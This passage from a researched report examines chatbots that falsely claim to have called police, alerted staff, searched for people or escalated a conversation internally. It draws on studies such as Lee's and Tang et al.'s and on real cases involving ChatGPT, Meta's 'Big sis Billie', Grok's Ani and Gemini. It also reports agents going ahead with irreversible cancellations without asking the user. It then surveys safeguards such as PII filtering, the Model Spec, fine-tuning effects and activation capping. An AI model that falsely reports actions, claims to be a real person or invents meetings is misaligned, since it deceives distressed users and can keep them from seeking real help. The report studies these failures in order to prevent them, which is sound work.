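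None of the models refused to engage. Replies without a false claim typically offered sympathy, practical steps such as rinsing a wound, legal information, and an instruction to call the police or tell the staff. Replies with a false claim usually left out that instruction. This omission is the most worrying detail in the study, because a user who believes the assistant has called for help has less reason to seek it.

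### The crew member and the cold compress

In the flight condition, the model could have passed the problem to a human crew member who was present and able to deal with it. Some models did this, while others claimed to take actions they couldn't perform. Grok made a false claim in all 100 sessions. It described giving physical care itself, for example by applying a cold compress.

Lee thinks Grok's replies have a different cause from the rest. They look like deliberate simulation, in which the product acts out a scene to keep the user immersed. The coding rule still counts them, because the model cannot physically hold a compress.

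This may be the least deceptive result in the study, because a passenger with a sore head can tell that nobody has put anything cold on it. A claim to have alerted the crew is much easier to believe, but both count equally in the percentages. Lee's only evidence of whether Grok's maker intended these replies is the replies themselves, and the same model made no false claims in the partner conflict.

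### How a role could become a promise

Lee explains most of the false claims by a gap in the instructions that operators give their models. The explanation has four steps:

1. The operator gives the model a role but doesn't tell it what the software can do.
2. A person in that role could summon staff, file a report or call the police, and the model infers that it can do so too.
3. Its training to be helpful pushes it to do something for the person in trouble.
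4. If training has also taught it what to say when it cannot act, such as referring the user to a crisis service, it says that. Otherwise it promises to act.

The last step is meant to explain the results for partner conflict. Seriousness alone can't explain the claims, because the partner scenes included weapons and bleeding injuries, while some of the everyday disputes involved no injury. But developers train models carefully for conversations about domestic violence, and probably never for a quarrel over seats. If Lee is right, training a model to be more helpful without teaching it its limits should produce more false promises.

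A simpler possible explanation is that a role in the partner scenes implies fewer powers, because a couple's quarrel, unlike a water park, usually has no staff or security guards to call. Lee had no access to the models' training data and presents the account as an interpretation that fits the results.

### Promises without standing

Lee connects the second step to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. When the person appointed to name a ship says "I name this ship" and breaks the bottle, the ship gets its name. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) imagines a passer-by who smashes the bottle and announces a name of his own. The ship remains unnamed because he had no standing to name it, and Austin calls this a misfire. But a man who says "I promise" without meaning it has still promised, and Austin classes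 this as an abuse.

On Lee's reading, "I'll contact the police" misfires when a chatbot produces it because the operator has given the model the title of assistant but not the standing to act as one.

The comparison is a little loose. People don't need to be appointed to a position to make a promise, and Austin requires only that they think the act feasible. A later philosopher, John Searle, added the requirement that the speaker can actually perform the act. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bases its test of chatbot promises on that requirement. Some of Lee's examples aren't promises, such as "I have called the police", which is a false report.

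Magnus and colleagues go further and argue that a chatbot lacks the agency and social standing to apologise, however well it words the apology. If the same holds for promising, then every promise from a chatbot misfires, even a spirit character's promise to search when the chatbot has a working search tool. A chatbot's lack of standing therefore can't distinguish promises that mislead users from those that turn out fine. That requires looking at the deployment, as Tang and colleagues do when they call a promise empty if nothing in the model's tools or running environment could carry it out.

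### How well the account holds up

Lee used a single wording for each condition, so the 13,600 sessions are repeated runs of 17 texts. When a model made a false claim in 100 out of 100 sessions, the 95% confidence interval is 96% to 100%, but it applies only to that exact text. Results can vary widely between texts. GPT made claims in at least 86% of the sessions for the restaurant dispute and in at most 36% of the sessions for the other five disputes with several speakers. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, making claims in 13% of the restaurant sessions and 55% of the others.

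Counting offers as claims also makes the percentages harder to interpret, because a combined rate doesn't show how many users would have thought help was on its way. A user who reads "I've called the staff" may stop looking for help, while one who reads "do you want me to call the staff?" hasn't answered yet. Lee's reason for including offers is still sound, since the model couldn't have called anyone even if the user had said yes.

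In the comparison between formats, the version with several speakers also had the overheard style and the layout instructions, so any of the three could have raised the rate. Lee notes that the same instructions produced few claims in the partner conflict, so they can't be enough on their own. Several voices may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to protective roles. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in simulated workplace chats, where only the person who received a promise should be able to cancel it. Larger models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated one.

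Lee accessed the commercial models through developer interfaces, and consumer apps may behave differently too. In a follow-up study, *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok an account of an injury after a quarrel, 30 times each through developer interfaces and 30 times each in the text apps. Through the developer interfaces, no reply included a question about whether the user was safe. In the apps, the question appeared in 28 of 30 replies from Gemini and 23 from Claude, but in only four from GPT and none from Grok. The apps and the developer interfaces ran different versions of the models, which may explain part of the gap.

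The study's biggest weakness is that it didn't test whether the role caused the claims. Lee's two planned comparisons varied the format and the subject of the conflict, but not the role.

Tang and colleagues gave four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder, a callback or remembering an allergy for next time. With no tools and no information about its limits, a plain assistant failed in 45.9% of replies. It promised something impossible in 37.2% and claimed to have done something it hadn't in 8.7%. The automatic checker flagged too many replies, but at least 31.5% failed even when every doubtful case is excluded. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%.

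They also compared "You are a helpful assistant" with a support agent for a fictional utility company. The support persona made fewer empty promises. When the models had basic tools such as a clock and document search, but no way to act later, it failed in 18.3% of replies and the plain assistant in 32.8%. Lee's account would seem to predict the opposite, since a real support agent can arrange a callback.

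This counts against the idea that any role with implied powers makes a model overclaim. It is weaker evidence about protective roles, because nobody in these requests was in danger and there was little distress. The support persona also had an extra tool for looking up accounts. Tang and colleagues don't count offers, so their test would pass some replies that Lee would code as false claims.

Their plain assistant's failures show that a model can make false promises without being given a special role. Training may be one reason. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that training models to reason more made them invent more tool use, even when they were trained on mathematics problems that involved no tools.

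### Whether the models are only acting

This could also be ordinary role-play. A water-park assistant would say "I'll call security", so the line, like the spirit's promise, need not depend on any inference about the model's powers.

Lee replies that a persona is supposed to set the model's tone, not let it make up real-world actions. A person who needs help and reads that it is coming when it isn't has received false information about the service, whatever caused the model to write it.

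That answers the question of harm well, and an example from Magnus and colleagues supports it. A character in a computer game can apologise for stealing from the player's character, and everyone understands that the apology is part of the game. If it apologises for forgetting the player's real birthday, the pretence extends to the real person. The same is true of a promise to call the police about a real injury.

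Lee's results are much weaker evidence about cause, because models could produce all of them by playing a character, with their safety training interrupting the role-play when the subject is domestic violence.

Two other experiments suggest that the models are quite likely acting. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open models how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona, or as a plain AI assistant, they acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of answers. When Diep told them they were professionals such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, the share fell to 36.2%. One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The models could identify themselves as AI, but the persona often stopped them from doing so.

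The persona's wording also affected how often models disclosed that they were AI. In a separate test with the neurosurgeon, they did so in 22.7% of answers. Changing "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" lowered this to 12.4%, as one would expect if the models were acting and the new wording encouraged them to commit more to the role. Adding a sentence that told them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised it to 66.6%. The prompt kept the neurosurgeon role throughout, so a model doesn't have to drop its character to be truthful about itself. But Diep's prompt gave the neurosurgeon 25 years of experience, whereas Lee's models were given only a job title and made up the powers themselves.

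In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, then had the model play historical figures such as Darwin. Prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on what it represented as true. Even after Llama 3.3 70B was further trained on a character's answers, that character's false beliefs scored only 0.05 higher, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

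If claims about tools work the same way, the model in Lee's second step would be speaking for a character who has these powers, rather than inferring that it has them itself. But they may not work the same way, because models are trained on a great deal of text about the ether and the age of the Earth, while a model may have no settled representation of which tools it has in a particular app. Nobody seems to have run this test on statements such as "I can make phone calls".

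### From the water park to the spirit

Lee observed the effect only in protective roles and leaves open whether it occurs in others, so applying any of this to a character who can find anyone is an inference.

The spirit should be more likely than the water-park assistant to make false promises, because its description states its power outright. Lee's models had to infer from a job title what powers they might have. A model playing the spirit only has to take its instructions at face value to say "I will find her number."

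The pressure to help is probably weaker than it would be with a user who is bleeding. A man who has lost touch with a former partner may be sad, but the model has less reason to reassure him that something is being done. However, the spirit exists to grant this kind of request, which may also push the model to reassure him.

The fourth step of Lee's account implies that people with better reasons for asking may receive more false promises. Developers train models to decline requests for private people's addresses, so a standard reply exists, as it does for domestic violence. If a request for a former partner's number sets off that reply, the spirit would refuse and promise nothing. A man looking for his lost brother sounds more innocent, so his request may not set it off, and the spirit could then make him a false promise.

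Research on real conversations gives some reason to expect such promises outside protective roles. The coding scheme in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) lists claiming to have access to private data as an example of a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that varies three things independently:

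- **The persona.** One spirit can find anyone. The other has the same voice and manner but only tells stories about the house it haunts.
- **Search.** The model either has a search tool or has none.
- **The capability boundary.** The instructions either state what the app can and cannot do, or leave it out.

This gives eight conditions. The storytelling spirit is included to separate the effect of claimed powers from the effect of sounding like a ghost. Researchers should also run the same test on a plain assistant to measure how often the model makes such promises when it isn't playing a character.

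The requests should come from one user at a time, use many different wordings, and seek contact details for a mix of lost brothers, former partners and plumbers. Everyone mentioned should be invented. The search tool can return made-up pages listing phone numbers reserved for fiction, just as Tang and colleagues used simulated tools that could not reach anyone.

The researchers should separately record offers, promises, claims to be searching and invented numbers. When the model has a search tool, a promise should count as backed only if the software's log shows a query for the right person in the same turn. Tang and colleagues applied a looser version of this rule to models with a scheduling tool, checking only that the model had called a suitable tool. They found that 7.6% of the promises that needed a call came without one, excluding replies that asked the user for missing details.

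The competing explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Finder compared with storyteller, no search | When the instructions state the limits | When search is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model infers powers from its description | Many more false promises | The difference mostly disappears | It usually runs the search it promises |
| The model is acting | Many more false promises | Much of the difference remains | It often promises without searching |
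| The model has a general habit of promising | Little difference | Both make fewer | Both sometimes promise without searching |

The most informative number would be the change in the gap between the two spirits. Let p be the share of replies that contain a false promise when the model cannot search:

change = (p_finder − p_storyteller, limits unstated) − (p_finder − p_storyteller, limits stated)

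A large positive value would favour Lee's account. A value near zero, with a wide gap between the spirits in both cases, would favour the acting explanation. The result might well fall in between, since an actor can also follow instructions, as Diep's neurosurgeons did when told to answer honestly.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. In Tang and colleagues' test, the two personas failed in 18.3% and 32.8% of replies. Researchers would need about 140 different requests for each persona to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller effects, including a modest change in the gap, would take many more requests to detect. With open models, researchers could also use Sturgeon and colleagues' method to check whether the finder's description changes how the model represents the statement that it can search the web.

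Tang and colleagues scored a single reply, but each conversation should continue for at least one more message, because a user who has been promised a number will come back and ask for it. The spirit then has to admit that it never searched, promise again or make up a number. Only a made-up number can lead the user to call or text a stranger.

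## False promises and invented addresses in real conversations

Nobody in the experiments on false promises was really waiting for the police or a callback, so the results can't show what happens when a user believes such a promise. Chat logs, news reports and lawsuits show that users may wait for help that isn't coming, travel to a meeting the chatbot invented, or contact or suspect a stranger. Few of these records involve a request for someone's phone number, and nearly all come from people who were harmed.

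### Nineteen people's chat logs

The largest set of records is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Nineteen users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or their families, supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or a chatbot might do and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the messages with them.

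The code for misrepresented abilities applies when a chatbot claims a power or a limit that it doesn't have. The researchers' examples include claims to perform physical tasks or access private data, and commitments the chatbot can't plausibly honor, such as keeping information private. The code covers much more than false promises, including a chatbot's descriptions of having a body in a sexual scene. But it excludes claims about things a chatbot can do, such as searching the internet, so the count might miss a spirit that falsely claims to be searching.

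Gemini applied the code to 83,342 chatbot messages. On average, these made up 36.7% of the chatbot messages in a participant's conversations, and all 19 participants received at least five. The average weights participants equally so that one person, who supplied nearly a third of all the messages, doesn't dominate the result.

These labels are unreliable. The researchers checked 20 messages for this code by hand, with three people judging each one. Gemini had marked 14 of the 20 as misrepresentations, and a majority of the human judges agreed on only five. The appendix gives a kappa of 0.25 between Gemini and the human majority, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the human judges, kappa was 0.38. The paper's discussion of its limitations gives 0.08 and 0.45 instead, without explaining the discrepancy.

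If only five in 14 of Gemini's labels are right across the whole collection, and Gemini missed no cases, the average falls from 36.7% to about 13%. The sample is so small that anything from 6% to 22% is plausible. The researchers think two of the human judges also made a mistake when they passed a message in which the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground.

Conversations tended to continue for more messages after a chatbot misrepresented its abilities than after other chatbot messages at the same relative point. Misrepresentation of ability was among the seven codes most strongly linked to longer conversations. False claims may keep people talking, or long conversations may lead chatbots to make more false claims, but the analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

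Within three messages of a user treating the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 1.3 times as likely as usual to misrepresent its abilities and 2.3 times as likely to claim to be sentient. The link with misrepresenting abilities is modest, and it may only mean that both things happen in the same kind of conversation.

The sample would overstate the problem in ordinary use even if every label were correct. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They also replaced names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers with fake ones to protect the participants' privacy. The published results therefore can't show whether any of these chatbots gave out a real person's contact details.

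One participant complained to a chatbot that its account of what it could access kept changing: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't".

### A report that nobody received

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over about 300 hours. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. After Google's Gemini helped him see that this wasn't true, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to its maker, OpenAI.

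ChatGPT told Brooks it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it said that phrases like "report yourself" automatically triggered a critical flag, and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session by hand. It also claimed to have submitted several of these flags.

None of this was true. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, read the full transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler found ChatGPT could not start a human review. It also could not detect whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged a conversation, so its claim would have had no basis even if they had.

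Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

Brooks was sensible to ask for proof, but the chatbot only invented more details. A user who asks the spirit how it will find his former partner's number could be misled in the same way, because the same model produces both the promise and the explanation. He would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a confirmation e-mail from the company.

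The exchange resembles Protective Capacity Hallucination, since ChatGPT told a person in distress that help was on its way. But it did so without being given a protective role, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a plain assistant also makes impossible promises. ChatGPT had also spent weeks agreeing with Brooks about a fantasy, so a habit of telling him what he wanted to hear may explain the claims just as well.

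Despite the promise, Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological effect on him. He received generic replies, including advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him, so the false report wasn't the only reason he got no help. A more trusting user might never have written, and OpenAI's staff might never have learned that the user needed help.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

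### Meetings with people who do not exist

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue had had a stroke in 2017, and his family said he had recently become confused and got lost in his own neighbourhood. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, draws on the transcript of the conversation, which is only about a thousand words long.

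The persona sent him flirtatious messages and proposed a meeting. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it repeatedly told him that it was. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a New York street address, an apartment number and a door code. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his son called the police, who told the family they couldn't keep him at home. He hurried off to catch a train after dark, fell near a car park, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

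The address belonged to the character, so sharing it could not violate a third party's privacy, and a rule against giving out private people's addresses would not have covered it. It could still do harm because the persona was telling a confused man that it was a real woman, and he might go there to meet her.

Horwitz doesn't say whether the building exists. If it does, Wongbandue could have ended up at a stranger's door late at night.

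He was making the trip only because of the chat, though the fall was an accident that could have happened on another trip. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the persona hadn't claimed to be real. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the persona's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

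Meta's internal standards for chatbots were more than 200 pages long and did not restrict personas from claiming to be real or proposing to meet users. Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie invited a Reuters reporter on a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

People without cognitive impairment can also act on an invented meeting. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes the case of Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter who had trained as a crisis-line counsellor. She was using ChatGPT to work on scripts in spring 2025 when it began to describe her past lives and named itself Solara. She says she never asked it to role-play. The chatbot told her that her soulmate would meet her on 27 April, just before sunset, by a bench overlooking the sea at a nature reserve on the Californian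 coast.

Small visited the reserve beforehand and found no bench. ChatGPT told her it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a nearby beach. She waited there until after dark, but nobody came. ChatGPT then promised a second meeting, at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May at 3:14 p.m., and she waited there too.

She had also asked whether the soulmate was real. CBS News quotes ChatGPT's reply: "She is not theoretical. She is not imaginary." As with Brooks, her questions and her visit to the reserve led to new details that kept the story going. The places were real and only the person was invented, so looking up the places would have made the story more believable.

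According to Small, ChatGPT briefly dropped the Solara voice after the first failed meeting. It apologised and said that if it had led her to expect something in real life, that wasn't true. Then it resumed the character and said her soulmate hadn't been ready. This fits the view that a model may be acting when it makes such promises, since it could give a truthful answer as soon as it left the role. It also shows that a single correction may achieve little if the character soon returns.

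### Real people in the story

There seems to be no well-documented case of a companion or therapist character giving out a private person's real phone number or home address. But in two cases, characters brought real people or places into a false story.

After his cat died in August 2025, Adam Hourican, a retired civil servant in Northern Ireland, began talking to Ani, a character in the Grok app, for up to five hours a day. Ani told him that its maker, xAI, was watching them and had discussed him at meetings. It named the staff it said had taken part. According to PC Gamer, he looked up the names and found that they belonged to real employees.

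Hiru News adds that Ani claimed to have read xAI's meeting logs and that the list included junior staff as well as executives. Ani also named a real Northern Irish company and said xAI was paying it to follow Hourican. He recorded many of the conversations and later shared them with the BBC.

He took the real names as evidence that Ani's story was true. But the names could have come from training text or a web search, so they didn't show that Ani had read any meeting logs. A correct phone number from the spirit could similarly mislead a user into thinking its claimed powers were real. Ani's story also put the named employees at some risk, because it gave a frightened man reason to think they were plotting against him.

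The second case is a lawsuit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, who killed himself after a series of delusions involving Gemini (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the family's allegation that Gemini adopted a persona Jonathan had never asked for and called him its husband. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute.

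The complaint describes something very close to a false promise to look somebody up. Gavalas photographed the number plate of a black car and sent the picture to Gemini. In the reply quoted by International Business Times UK, Gemini said it was "running it now" and then linked the car to a supposed surveillance operation. Gemini ran no such search. The Miami Herald reports that Gemini also warned him that "they" had followed him home.

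The car's owner was a stranger wrongly identified as an enemy. The engineer in Spain whose number chatbots gave out received unwanted calls, but a false accusation can put someone in physical danger. The suit also alleges that Gemini sent Gavalas to a real storage site near Miami's airport on 29 September 2025 to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, and that he went there with knives. Any driver who had arrived in a similar truck might have been attacked.

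Users can also contact strangers for a false reason, using details that are correct and public. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks e-mailed safety officials across North America about his supposed discovery. One participant in the chat-log study decided to notify space agencies about a way of seeing into the future. Such a message takes a few minutes of an official's time and may deeply embarrass the sender later.

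### Why the cases cannot give a rate

By October 2025, researchers had counted at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long chatbot conversations, according to Nolan. ChatGPT alone then had about 800 million weekly users. If one in a million of them acted on a false promise each week, there would be 800 cases a week, and journalists would never hear about most of them. The 17 reports are consistent with that rate or with a far lower one.

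The share of conversations that end in this kind of harm can be written as a product:

harm rate = c × b × h

Here c is the share of conversations in which the chatbot makes a false promise, b is the share of those promises that users believe, and h is the share of believed promises that lead to harm. In every case above, the chatbot made a false promise and the user at least half believed it, so the cases can't be used to estimate c, b or h. The experiments by Lee and by Tang and colleagues measure something like c, but under artificial conditions. Estimating b and h would require a random sample of real conversations and a way to follow up with the users, including those who dismissed the promise and closed the app.

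The companies have records of these conversations, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis, but not how many receive false promises. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI didn't describe its method in detail and warned that later figures might not be comparable. Santa Clara University quotes Adler, who cautions that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

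The records also involve older products. Where the researchers could identify the model in the chat logs, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. Small also used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Newer models may make fewer false promises, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Tang and colleagues' test. About 12% of the chats were with GPT-5, and the researchers still found sycophancy and delusional content there, but they didn't have enough data to compare the two models.

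## Safeguards in training, in the model and in the product

Developers can add safeguards when they choose a model's training text, when they train its behaviour, while the model runs, and in the software around it. Each safeguard prevents only some of the four outcomes. For example, if a developer deletes a woman's phone number from the training text, the model can't recite it from memory, but it can still find the number online or invent a different one.

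### Removing contact details from training text

The usual filter searches the training text for patterns that match contact details, such as three digits, a hyphen, three digits, a hyphen and four digits for a phone number. It then deletes the matches or replaces them with a marker. Other tools use a language model to recognise personal details from their context. According to Subramani and colleagues, these tools are slightly more accurate than patterns but far too slow for huge training datasets.

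Patterns miss anything in an unexpected format. The strongest existing set that Subramani and colleagues tested could not detect American phone numbers with the country code +1. The developers of OLMo, an open model, had used those patterns to clean its training text, so numbers in that format probably stayed in. Subramani and colleagues added a pattern for the country code, but their set still covers only North American numbers, so it would not match the nine-digit Spanish mobile number that chatbots gave out as a pharmacy's.

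Patterns also match many numbers that aren't phone numbers. The new set found about 1.45 million apparent phone numbers in the Pile, but judging by the researchers' hand checks, only 21% were genuine. One false match was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many computer programs can store, which begins with a Dallas area code. E-mail addresses are easier to recognise because they contain an @ sign, and 77% of the e-mail matches were genuine.

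These percentages don't show how many genuine numbers the patterns missed, which matters more for privacy. To find out, many people would have to read the training documents, and Subramani and colleagues point out that this would itself expose the details. They recommend aggressive filtering, but they did not train a model on filtered text to see how much it helps.

An imperfect filter could still be useful because memorisation depends heavily on repetition. If an e-mail signature appears 100 times and the filter removes 90 copies, ten remain, and in Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, models rarely reproduced an address that appeared only ten times. But copies of a signature usually share a format, so a filter that matches patterns will tend to remove all of them or none.

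Filtering removes the plumber's business number along with private ones, but a search tool can find the business number again and show the user its source.

### Written rules and refusal training

When the details come from a web page or a database, the model itself has to withhold them. Developers write rules for this and train their models to follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

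The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires the model to refuse requests for private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". The rule has the document's highest level of authority, so neither a company's spirit persona nor a user's request can override it.

What counts as private depends partly on the context, and the worked examples are close to Nissenbaum's view. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the model should give the office number. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer the office number or help through official channels. The model should list estate agents in a Texan city with their contact details, because agents publish these to attract customers.

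OpenAI treats a needless refusal as a violation too. In another example, a user wants to propose a partnership to a company and asks for all its employees' home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details. The model should withhold these but help the user approach the company another way. Both a plan to collect the details and a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" break the rules.

Under the rule, the model should also cite sources where possible when it gives personal data. This could reduce harm from invented numbers, because a user can check whether the number is on the cited page.

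The document makes an exception for material that the user supplies. If a user pastes in a message containing private details and asks for a translation, the model may reproduce the details but not add to them or fetch more from a link. The document allows no other exceptions based on context, so the model shouldn't give out a real woman's number even in a fictional setting.

A rule works only as well as the model is trained to follow it. More than six months after OpenAI published this edition, MIT Technology Review reported that ChatGPT had given out a professor's home address. This clearly broke the rule, and no persona was involved. xAI's terms, as Futurism reported them, relied on the user to respect other people's privacy, which is an even weaker safeguard.

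According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec's guidance in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty, so the current wording may differ.

### When further training weakens privacy

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement about when to share information, even if none of the examples contains a privacy violation.

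The researchers used a language model to write 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful replies. In one reply, the assistant looked through the user's e-mails and files whenever they seemed relevant. In the other, it asked for permission first. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on each set of replies, then tested the copies on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model must handle somebody's information appropriately.

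Models trained on the replies that didn't ask for permission lost an average of 70.2% of their accuracy, while those trained on the replies that did ask lost less than 1.5%. A 70.2% loss would take a model from being right in 90% of the scenarios to being right in about 27%.

Calling this training harmless is a little generous. An office assistant may be entitled to read its user's e-mail, but the examples taught the model to use private information without asking. The model then did the same in situations where it was inappropriate.

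Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets had smaller but more surprising effects. Conversations about emotional situations reduced PrivacyLens accuracy by 24.3% in GPT-4o-mini and 20.4% in GPT-4.1-mini. Real customer-support conversations reduced it by 17.1% and 18.9%, respectively. School mathematics problems made almost no difference. Adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations reduced accuracy further.

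Goel and colleagues define privacy collapse with two conditions:

average of [P(leak | context, fine-tuned) − P(leak | context, original)] > τ

|performance of fine-tuned model − performance of original model| ≤ ε

The first condition is that the chance of an inappropriate disclosure, averaged over many situations, rises by more than a threshold τ. The second is that scores on standard tests of ability and safety stay within a small margin ε. Both held for the models trained on emotional and customer-support conversations. Their scores on a test of explicitly malicious tasks changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge held steady or improved, so a company that checked only those scores would not detect the rise in inappropriate disclosures.

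PrivacyLens measures accuracy with multiple-choice questions, so a 20% drop doesn't mean a chatbot will leak in 20% more conversations. Five of the six models in the study were OpenAI models that newer ones have replaced, and the sixth was a small Llama model. None of the training data was role-play.

Even so, a companion app or a shop would probably use emotional or customer-support conversations for fine-tuning. If the furniture shop fine-tuned its spirit on old support chats, it could unintentionally make the model more likely to share a customer's number. The shop would need to repeat a privacy test after fine-tuning, because the developer's results for the original model would no longer apply.

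### Holding the model near its default character

Whoever runs a model can also adjust its internal activity as it writes. Lu and colleagues did this with the Assistant Axis, the direction that runs from the average role to a model's default character. Their method, called activation capping, sets a minimum position on that axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum position. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 7, the software adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, the software changes nothing.

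Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the position of the default Assistant's average reply. They applied it to eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But without capping, the personas produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful replies to roughly 26% to 36% of prompts. The researchers also chose the best setting by its results on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

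Capping doesn't necessarily stop a model from playing a character. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to be an information broker who helped with insider trading. With capping on, Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A spirit should treat a request for a private number the same way. However, a spirit kept close to the persona of a consultant may be rather dull. None of the four ability tests measured how well a model plays a part, so how much capping would harm an entertainment app is unknown.

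The prompts covered 44 kinds of harm, so the overall figure doesn't show how capping affects requests for contact details. Capping may do little about false promises, because the plain assistants in Tang and colleagues' experiment made many of them, and keeping a model near its default character can't remove a fault that character already has. Capping also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model through a developer's interface doesn't have.

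### Stating what the product cannot do

To prevent false promises, Lee recommends stating the limits of what the model can do in its instructions. The instructions for the text-only spirit might state that it cannot search the web, look anyone up, contact anyone or do anything between messages, and that it must never suggest otherwise.

Lee did not test this remedy. The argument for it rests on the partner-conflict conditions, where models rarely made false claims. Lee takes this as proof that specifying a response is enough. But if anything specified a response there, it was the models' training, and a few lines of instructions may work less well than training.

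Lee's counts of referrals to crisis lines also only partly support this explanation. When one person described the partner conflict, every model gave a crisis line in at least 76% of sessions, and none made a false claim. When two partners accused each other of similar things, no model gave a crisis line in more than 8% of sessions, yet seven of the eight models still made false claims in 5% of sessions or fewer. So a trained habit of referring people to crisis lines can't be the only thing that prevented false promises.

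Diep's experiment indirectly supports using instructions. Adding one sentence about answering honestly made models playing a neurosurgeon almost three times as likely to acknowledge being an AI. A sentence about missing search tools might work similarly. OpenAI also appears to treat the problem as one for training. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) says the August 2026 edition of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

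Where the limit appears may matter. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out irreversible tasks, such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named person. Two reservations matched, but the search tool returned only one. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking which one the user meant.

| Warning that the tool returns only the first match | Earlier models, average | Three newest models |
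|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| In the tool's description | 84% | 38% to 81% |
| In the search result itself | 79% | 3% to 14% |

The newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, responded far more to a warning next to the tool's result than to one in its description. Earlier models ignored both. This suggests that a reminder just before each reply might work better than a line at the top of the spirit's instructions, although the experiment measured actions, not promises.

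A capability boundary also has to stay accurate. If the company later adds a search tool and forgets to change the instructions, the spirit will wrongly deny that it can search. The company also may not want a boundary, since an app that sells sessions with an all-knowing spirit has an obvious reason to leave the spirit's limits unstated. Lee points out that a boundary can't restrain a provider that deliberately has its model act out abilities it doesn't have, and that such cases call for disclosure and governance instead.

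### Keeping records out of the model's reach

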